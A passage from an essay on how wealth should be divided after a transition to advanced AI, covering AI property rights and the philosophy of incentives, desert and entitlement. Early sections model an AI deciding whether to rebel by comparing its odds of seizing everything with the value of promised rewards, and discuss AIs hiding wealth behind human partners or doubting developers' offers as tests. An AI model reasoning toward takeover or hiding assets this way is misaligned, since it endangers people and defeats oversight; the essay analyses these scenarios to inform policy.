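The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. Assadi cites Soviet Russia, where industrial output fell by about 80% after the Bolsheviks confiscated factories and land, though a civil war was also under way. Salib and Goldstein describe how the Portuguese Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese, because a debtor might be imprisoned. Assadi expects this kind of damage, but the Inquisition kept seizing property despite it.

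The American government's removal of the Cherokees in the 1830s is harder for Assadi to explain. He argues that it was a damaging mistake, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and the wars with them grew worse. Yet American settlers continued to trust one another's titles to the land. A society can keep property secure for its members while robbing outsiders, provided that everyone knows who the outsiders are, and humans would be easy to identify as a group.

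Assadi accepts that his argument fails if a single AI becomes so powerful that it needs nobody else, or if AIs can coordinate so well that they no longer need property rights to live together. He therefore puts most of his hope in a slow transition, during which many kinds of AI join companies and markets alongside people. He sees only a 5–10% chance of a sudden explosion of progress driven by software alone. The clearest case he knows of in which a stronger group gained by taking everything is the British colonisation of Tasmania, where two societies with vastly different technology met suddenly and the weaker one had no authorities the British could negotiate with.

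### Owning nearly everything

Property rights for AIs could also keep the peace and still leave people with a tiny share of the world's wealth. Suppose AIs start with 1% of that wealth and increase their holdings by 30% a year, while people increase theirs by 10%. The AIs would own half of everything after about 28 years and 99% after about 55. People would be roughly 190 times richer by then, so those with limited wants might be content. But people would depend on laws that AIs had the money to influence, and anyone who wanted humanity to decide how to use the galaxies would have lost that chance.

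A government could limit how much AIs may own or how many copies of a system can hold property. But either limit would make the offer less attractive to the AIs, and they might hide their wealth behind human partners.

A law that let AIs refuse to work and keep their wages would also take something valuable from companies. A company that had spent $10 billion training an AI would get the money back only if the AI chose to pay, so companies would have a strong reason to oppose the law. Assadi counts this dependence on the AI's choice as an advantage, because it would give companies a strong reason to build AIs that wanted to repay them.

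### Whether an AI should believe the promise

An AI with no power to enforce a promise has to judge whether people will keep it. Suppose people offer an AI 5% of all resources after the transition if it cooperates. The AI values resources linearly and thinks there is a 20% chance that people will keep the promise. The offer is then worth as much to it as a guaranteed 1% of all resources, so it would rebel if it had more than a 1% chance of taking everything. If it fully believed the offer, it would rebel only if that chance were above 5%. Making people trustworthy enough for the AI to fully believe them could therefore do as much as offering a share five times as large.

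The AI would have good reasons to doubt an offer. Developers train it and control much of what it sees, so the offer might be a test or a lie. Humans who expect AIs to grow stronger may also want to attack before AIs become too strong to defeat. Salib and Goldstein think trade reduces this danger because humans would lose by ending the trade. But that reassures an AI only while people value its work more than a more obedient replacement's.

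A promise is easier to believe when it costs little to keep. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of every model it has released publicly for as long as the company exists. Storage costs little, so Anthropic has almost no reason to break its word. The commitment gives the models no property or share of anything, though it lets people revive them later.

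A larger promise would need someone other than the developer to hold the assets, such as an independent trust with a duty to spend them on what the AI had asked for. Human courts would still supervise the trust, and human voters could change the law. Developers could also start paying small sums now for honest work or for admissions of misbehaviour, so that later systems could check whether earlier ones had been paid as promised. However, prompt payment of $1,000 would be weak evidence that anyone would keep a far larger promise.

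## Whether incentives are a proper test of a just division

People could believe a promise of rewards after the transition, behave better because of it, and still end up with an unjust division. Hubinger judges rules partly by the conduct they encourage, but philosophers disagree about whether good incentives can make unequal shares just. They usually discuss doctors and entrepreneurs, but much of what they say also applies to researchers who hope to receive a galaxy as a reward.

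### Rawls and Cohen on paying for talent

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) makes incentives part of justice. His difference principle says that, once a society has secured equal liberties and fair opportunities, some people may have better prospects than others only if this improves the prospects of the worst off. For example, the hope of high profits might lead entrepreneurs to innovate faster, which could raise the wages of unskilled workers. For Rawls, something like this must be true for the entrepreneurs' advantage to be just, though he doesn't claim that it is true.

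The incomes in this table are invented.

| Arrangement | Talented person | Unskilled worker |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pay | 10 | 10 |
| Moderate incentives | 20 | 14 |
| Large incentives | 60 | 13 |
| Equal pay, but the talented person works as hard as under moderate incentives | 17 | 17 |

Among the first three arrangements, the difference principle favours moderate incentives because they give the worker the most. Someone who cared only about total income would choose large incentives. Rawls would call large incentives unjust, since the worker would gain if the talented person received less.

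Rawls doesn't think talented people deserve to earn more. He regards talent as the result of a natural lottery, and thinks that even the willingness to make an effort depends on a fortunate upbringing. In his view, only the benefit to others justifies their higher income.

In *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, G. A. Cohen (1991) accepts the difference principle but denies that it justifies such incentives. He would ask why people can't have the last arrangement in the table, when the only obstacle is that the talented person would choose to work less hard for 17 than for 20.

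Cohen's example is the British government's decision in 1988 to cut the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. Supporters argued that talented people would produce more and that the poor would benefit. Cohen doesn't dispute this, but imagines a rich person making the argument to a poor one. He compares this to a kidnapper telling a child's parents that children belong with their parents, that he won't return the child unless they pay, and that they should therefore pay. The parents may well be right to pay, but the kidnapper can't use this argument to justify himself, because he makes its second premise true. Likewise, talented people who say that the poor need them to have high incomes could remove that need themselves.

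Cohen acknowledges that refusing to work is very different from holding a hostage, and he accepts extra pay for unusually hard or unpleasant jobs. But he doesn't think people who sincerely believed in the difference principle would demand more than that. He gives the example of a doctor who could earn £40,000, though her needs and the burdens of the job would justify only about £15,000. If she took the lower salary, society could spend the other £25,000 on people who have less.

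She might answer that she needn't devote her whole life to the poor. Cohen agrees that people may give their own interests some weight. But that permission would justify a reasonable balance between her interests and theirs, whereas the market pays her whatever her scarce skills can command. *Incentives, Offers, and Community* (Frye 2017) defends incentives against Cohen's charge that they are incompatible with a real community.

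Suppose the AI executive offers to work on safety in return for a galaxy, and threatens to seize control of AI systems if she doesn't get it. She is closer to the kidnapper than the doctor is, because her refusal would put everyone in danger. But Cohen's objection doesn't apply to an engineer who wants compensation for dangerous work, or to Mara if she needs money for rent while she develops her test.

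### When nobody needs to be paid to work

If machines do all the valuable work after the transition, higher pay for surgeons or entrepreneurs will no longer benefit anyone else. Under the difference principle, most of the case for unequal incomes would disappear. Owners of capital might still need a reason to save, and Cohen deliberately leaves returns to capital out of his argument. But a public fund could save instead, unless private owners were much better at investing.

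The remaining argument for unequal shares is that they can influence what people do before the transition. Suppose society divides its resources equally but promises to set aside 0.1% for people who made AI safe, and this promise raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 81%. The promise then improves the prospects even of people who receive no reward, because what they can expect rises from 80% of a full equal share to about 80.9% (0.81 × 99.9%).

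The promise helps them only if contributors expected the reward. If nobody expected it, the chance of a good outcome stays at 80%, and paying the reward lowers an ordinary person's prospects to 79.9%. The difference principle therefore does not support a surprise prize, however much good the winner did.

Time inconsistency is a problem here too, because someone who first applied the difference principle after the transition would cancel even an expected reward. But in Rawls's *Justice as Fairness*, people choose their principles of justice once and for all, before they know how things will turn out for them. Citizens who had adopted such a reward as part of a just scheme would have no reason to reconsider it when payment was due.

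Cohen could still object that the reward was necessary only because the contributors would otherwise have refused to help. If AI researchers shared what he calls an ethos of justice, they would do the work anyway and leave the 0.1% to everyone else. No government can create such an ethos by law alone, though, and researchers may not develop one before the transition.

Great abundance would also change the case for equality. Cohen says that the egalitarians he has in mind object to hardship and have no strong opinion about inequality between millionaires and billionaires. If everyone had a comfortable life, these egalitarians might not mind if Mara owned a galaxy. The difference principle applies however rich people are, so it would still require her galaxy to benefit whoever had the least, even if that person had a million watts.

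### What contributors might deserve

Suppose Mara publishes her test anonymously and expects nothing in return. Twenty years later, people discover that it prevented a disaster and that she wrote it. A reward now can't have influenced her, and the decision-theoretic argument for rewarding people who foresaw a reward doesn't apply to her. Many people would still feel they owed her something. On this view, contributors deserve a reward for what they did, whether or not the reward improves anyone's behavior.

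Rawls would reply that Mara was lucky to have the ability, education and character that made her work possible. But people admire courage without asking how someone came to be brave. It may also be possible to rule out rewards for some kinds of luck but not others. New Left Review quotes Cohen as objecting to inequality that reflects lucky circumstances, but not to inequality that reflects how hard people work or how they choose between income and leisure. That would support rewarding Mara for her long hours, but not for her talent.

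Defenders of desert also disagree about what makes someone deserving. If results matter, Mara deserves more than a colleague who worked just as hard on a test that failed through bad luck, but if only effort matters, they deserve the same. Motives could matter too, in which case someone who saved the world by taking a reckless gamble might deserve blame rather than a reward. Judging motives would avoid rewarding the gambles that a survivors-only prize encourages, but we would again have to find a way to measure them.

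The size of a deserved reward is also hard to determine. If Mara gave up $2 million in salary, society could repay her many times over without giving her a single star. If she deserves a share of the value she created, and her test saved 8 billion lives, almost no reward would be too large. But a surgeon who saves a patient's life doesn't acquire a right to half of what the patient later earns. Someone may deserve gratitude, honour and a generous income without deserving to own a galaxy.

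### Entitlement and unowned stars

Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) bases justice on how people came to own what they have, rather than on incentives or desert. On his entitlement theory, a person owns something justly if she justly acquired it when nobody owned it, or received it through a just transfer such as a sale or gift. A further principle covers how to correct past injustices. A founder who fairly acquired her shares in an AI company would therefore be entitled to her profits even if she did nothing to deserve them and nobody else benefited from letting her keep them.

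Nobody owns the stars, so the theory needs to explain how someone could come to own one. John Locke argued that people acquire unclaimed land by mixing their labour with it. *Owning Asteroids* (2026) applies this to a mining company, which seems to have a claim to an asteroid that it turns into a productive mine. But profitable mining would also give the company a reason to grab as many asteroids as it could.

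Nozick himself asks whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars would own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. He also doubts that mixing labour with something is enough to make it one's own, since pouring his can of tomato juice into the sea would waste the juice without making the sea his.

Locke added a condition, now called the Lockean proviso, that people who take something must leave "enough and as good" for others. A strict reading of this could forbid all permanent ownership. If Zoe arrives when nothing is left to claim, then Yusuf, who took the last piece, has wronged her. But the person before Yusuf left him a piece that he couldn't rightfully claim, so she wronged him too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first owner.

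Nozick avoids this result with a weaker proviso, which counts the loss of free use but not the loss of a chance to become an owner. Someone who takes a thing must compensate anyone left worse off because they can no longer use it freely. The owner of the only water hole in a desert therefore may not charge whatever he likes, and someone who owns one of several may not get around the rule by buying up the rest. Nozick thinks ordinary markets would rarely allow this because prices would rise as one buyer acquired more, but he imagines a buyer who makes secret bids to all the owners at once. Advanced AI could make such a plan easier.

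The weaker proviso would restrain owners very little in space. Nobody uses the Andromeda galaxy today, so a company could claim it without depriving anyone of an existing use. The company might even take all the sunlight that misses Earth, since people could live as before on the one part in two billion that arrives here now. Workers who lost their wages to AI would have no complaint under the proviso either, since Nozick excludes losses caused by competition.

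But another of Nozick's examples suggests a stricter limit. Someone finds a medicinal substance in a remote place and takes all of it. At first she makes nobody worse off, because nobody else would have found it. Over time, it becomes more likely that others would have found it, so Nozick suggests that her right to it might be limited, perhaps by restricting what she can leave to her heirs. He uses similar reasoning to defend time limits on patents.

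If a company reaches a star two years before its rivals could, Nozick's argument about ownership might give it exclusive use for only about two years. After that, the rivals could say they would have been using the star themselves, and the company might owe them compensation for any of the star's fuel it had already burned. Developers would then gain much less from winning a race for space by a few months, even though the argument isn't about incentives.

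### Equal claims to nature

Left-libertarians agree with Nozick that people own themselves and, broadly, what they make from resources they own, but they don't accept that the first to arrive can keep most of nature without compensating others. Steiner and Vallentyne (2009) argue in *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice* that because no human made natural resources, everyone has an equal claim to the opportunities they provide. Someone may take more than an equal share only if she compensates those left with less.

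Steiner and Vallentyne reject a weaker rule, under which people could take as much as they liked if everyone else had enough for a decent life. Suppose nature could give everyone a wonderful life, but one person destroys so much of nature that the others can have only a decent life. Steiner and Vallentyne think she has wronged them. A company that took the galaxy and left everyone else a comfortable Earth would wrong them in the same way.

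People who come into existence after the transition have equal claims too. Suppose ten people share 90 units of natural resources and have nine each. If natural forces then bring 20 more people into existence, each person's fair share falls to three, and the first ten must give up the rest or pay compensation. Likewise, the first owner of a galaxy would own it only provisionally, because later people could have a claim to part of it.

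Steiner and Vallentyne treat deliberate procreation differently. Suppose two people have 30 units each, and one creates a third person. On their view, the parent must give the child all 30 units, and the other person's share stays the same. Equal shares give people an incentive to multiply, which this rule would weaken. But if parents can't provide enough, the duty passes to everyone else. A woman who made 900 copies of herself could fully provide for only one of them, so a society would still need to limit how many people each person could create.

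A contributor to Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory* (2012) objects that nobody has offered a plausible argument for an original equal right to the earth, and that proposals for such a right either clash with self-ownership or can't explain what an equal share would be. Vallentyne replies in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) that every rule for acquiring natural resources needs a justification, including one that favours whoever comes first. His reply seems especially strong for distant galaxies, where nobody has yet built a home or farmed.

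Both theories start from principles about rights that don't depend on incentives, but they use incentives to help apply those principles. Nozick points out that private owners tend to use resources productively and try new ideas, which helps him argue that people without property end up no worse off. Steiner and Vallentyne would tax large gifts to people who already have more than average opportunities, but usually at less than 100%, because a full tax would discourage donors from building up wealth to give away.

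### Equal chances and equal results

Two people can have equal chances and end up with very unequal shares. The economist John Harsanyi proposed judging social choices by adding up everyone's expected welfare. As *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains, he assumed that one prospect is at least as good as another if it is at least as good for everyone. He also assumed that moral judgements should follow the usual rules for rational choice under risk.

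Another economist, Peter Diamond, objected with a case like this. Ana and Ben need a kidney equally badly, and only one is available. On Harsanyi's view, giving it to Ana outright is exactly as good as tossing a coin, because one person benefits either way. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Ben a fair chance.

The next table applies the two views to a galaxy that Ana and Ben could divide. In the last column, each person values a share at its square root, so half the galaxy is worth about 0.71.

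| Division | Ana's chance of getting something | Ben's chance | Expected total if value is linear | Expected total if value is the square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gets everything | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| A coin toss decides who gets everything | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Each gets half | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1.41 |

Diamond's objection explains why the second row seems fairer than the first, but it doesn't make the second row as fair as the third. A coin toss is a good way to allocate a kidney because half a kidney would help neither patient. A galaxy can be divided, so Ben could reasonably ask why he should risk getting nothing. If 8 billion people each had an equal chance of winning everything, all but one of them would depend on the winner. If the winner promised them a decent minimum, the lottery would no longer be for everything.

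A race to build AI isn't even a fair lottery, because its leading developers are much more likely to win than a girl in Azerbaijan who also bears the danger.

Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish between judging prospects before and after people learn the outcome. They explain that the two approaches can agree when the probabilities are known but can conflict when they are not. If each country in the earlier square-root example believed it had an 80% chance of winning, both would prefer a peaceful race to an equal split. At least one would be wrong about its chances, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the race is fair.

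### Bargaining with people not yet born

One commenter on Hubinger's post appeals to the veil of ignorance, another idea associated with Rawls, to defend people born after the transition. Behind the veil, people choose rules without knowing who they will be.

Whether people behind the veil would refuse to give everything to the earliest generation depends on their preferences. Suppose 10 billion galaxies are available to 8 billion early people and 8 trillion later ones. Someone with an equal chance of being any of them has about a 0.1% chance of being early. If the early people own everything, she gets about 0.00125 galaxies on average, the same amount she would get for certain under equal division. If her preferences are linear, the two are worth the same to her. If they are satiable and a single star system would give her 99% of what she wants, equal division is almost 1,000 times better.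 Rawls's argument gives priority to the worst-off position, so it would also protect the later people.

The defender of equal shares for the living refuses to reason from behind the veil of ignorance. He says he cares about other people but isn't a utilitarian, and that helping someone can be rational when they would have used similar reasoning to decide whether to help him. He doubts this applies to later people, who may have very different minds. He also thinks it unlikely that he could have been born much later and still been himself.

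This is a good reply to an argument from self-interest. Early people control the resources, and people who don't exist yet have nothing to offer them. The defender sees a stronger case for helping people who would have been early if history had gone differently, since they might have made the same choice about him.

This reply is weaker against the moral argument. Rawls uses the veil to stop people from favouring rules that suit their own position, whether or not they could have occupied another one. Early people can't escape the argument by pointing out that they were born early, just as a rich man can't escape it by pointing out that he wasn't born poor. They could reject the demand for impartiality, but they would then need another reason why later people should accept the division.

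Another commenter says there are no real probabilities of being born early or late. He suggests weighting each position by how much a person's decisions there affect what happens. The early position would get a lot of weight, because people around the transition may settle the future of the galaxy. But greater influence doesn't entitle people to a larger share, just as a dictator isn't entitled to one because his decisions affect the most people.

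Early generations may have a practical reason to bargain with later ones after all. Steiner and Vallentyne point out that generations whose lives overlap can make deals that benefit both. If people alive at the transition live for thousands of years, they will share the world with many generations born later. Those later people could become partners, voters or enemies, and they might outnumber the original owners a thousand to one. An early generation that expects this has a selfish reason to leave them something, unless it also expects to control the AI systems that keep order.

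### Three views of how much incentives matter

The best reason to let incentives determine the division is that a fair division is worthless if nobody survives to receive it. Even the worst off may have reason to prefer an unequal rule, as with the 0.1% reserve. The argument holds only if the rewards improve the chance of survival by enough to cover their cost. It could also support paying people who threaten harm, though a society that knows it will face more threats might do better to refuse.

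Someone could instead use incentives to choose among divisions that already meet other requirements. Rawls gives incentives a limited role of this kind, since he puts equal liberty and fair opportunity before the difference principle. After the transition, a society might first guarantee everyone a good life, protect people born later and forbid cruelty, and then use a small part of what remains to reward safety work. The usefulness of that reward would then not justify the rest of the division. But people would still disagree about which requirements come first, and about what to do if meeting them all made disaster more likely.

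Cohen's argument supports a third view, that incentives matter for policy but can't make an inequality just. He notes that parents may be right to pay a ransom, and that a society may need to punish criminals even though this shows that something has gone wrong. In Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (1)* (2009), a contributor recalls telling Cohen that the difference principle was "merely a compromise with injustice", and says Cohen agreed. A society could therefore promise galaxies to safety researchers because it badly needed their help, without believing that anyone should have to make such an offer.

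If a galaxy is Mara's just share, she has a strong case for keeping it permanently and leaving it to her children. If society gives it to her only to get help that she should have given anyway, society has reason to offer as little as will work and to end the reward when she dies. But society would have to announce those limits before she began. If it promised her a permanent galaxy and she gave up another career because of it, taking the galaxy back would wrong her, even if the offer was a compromise with injustice.
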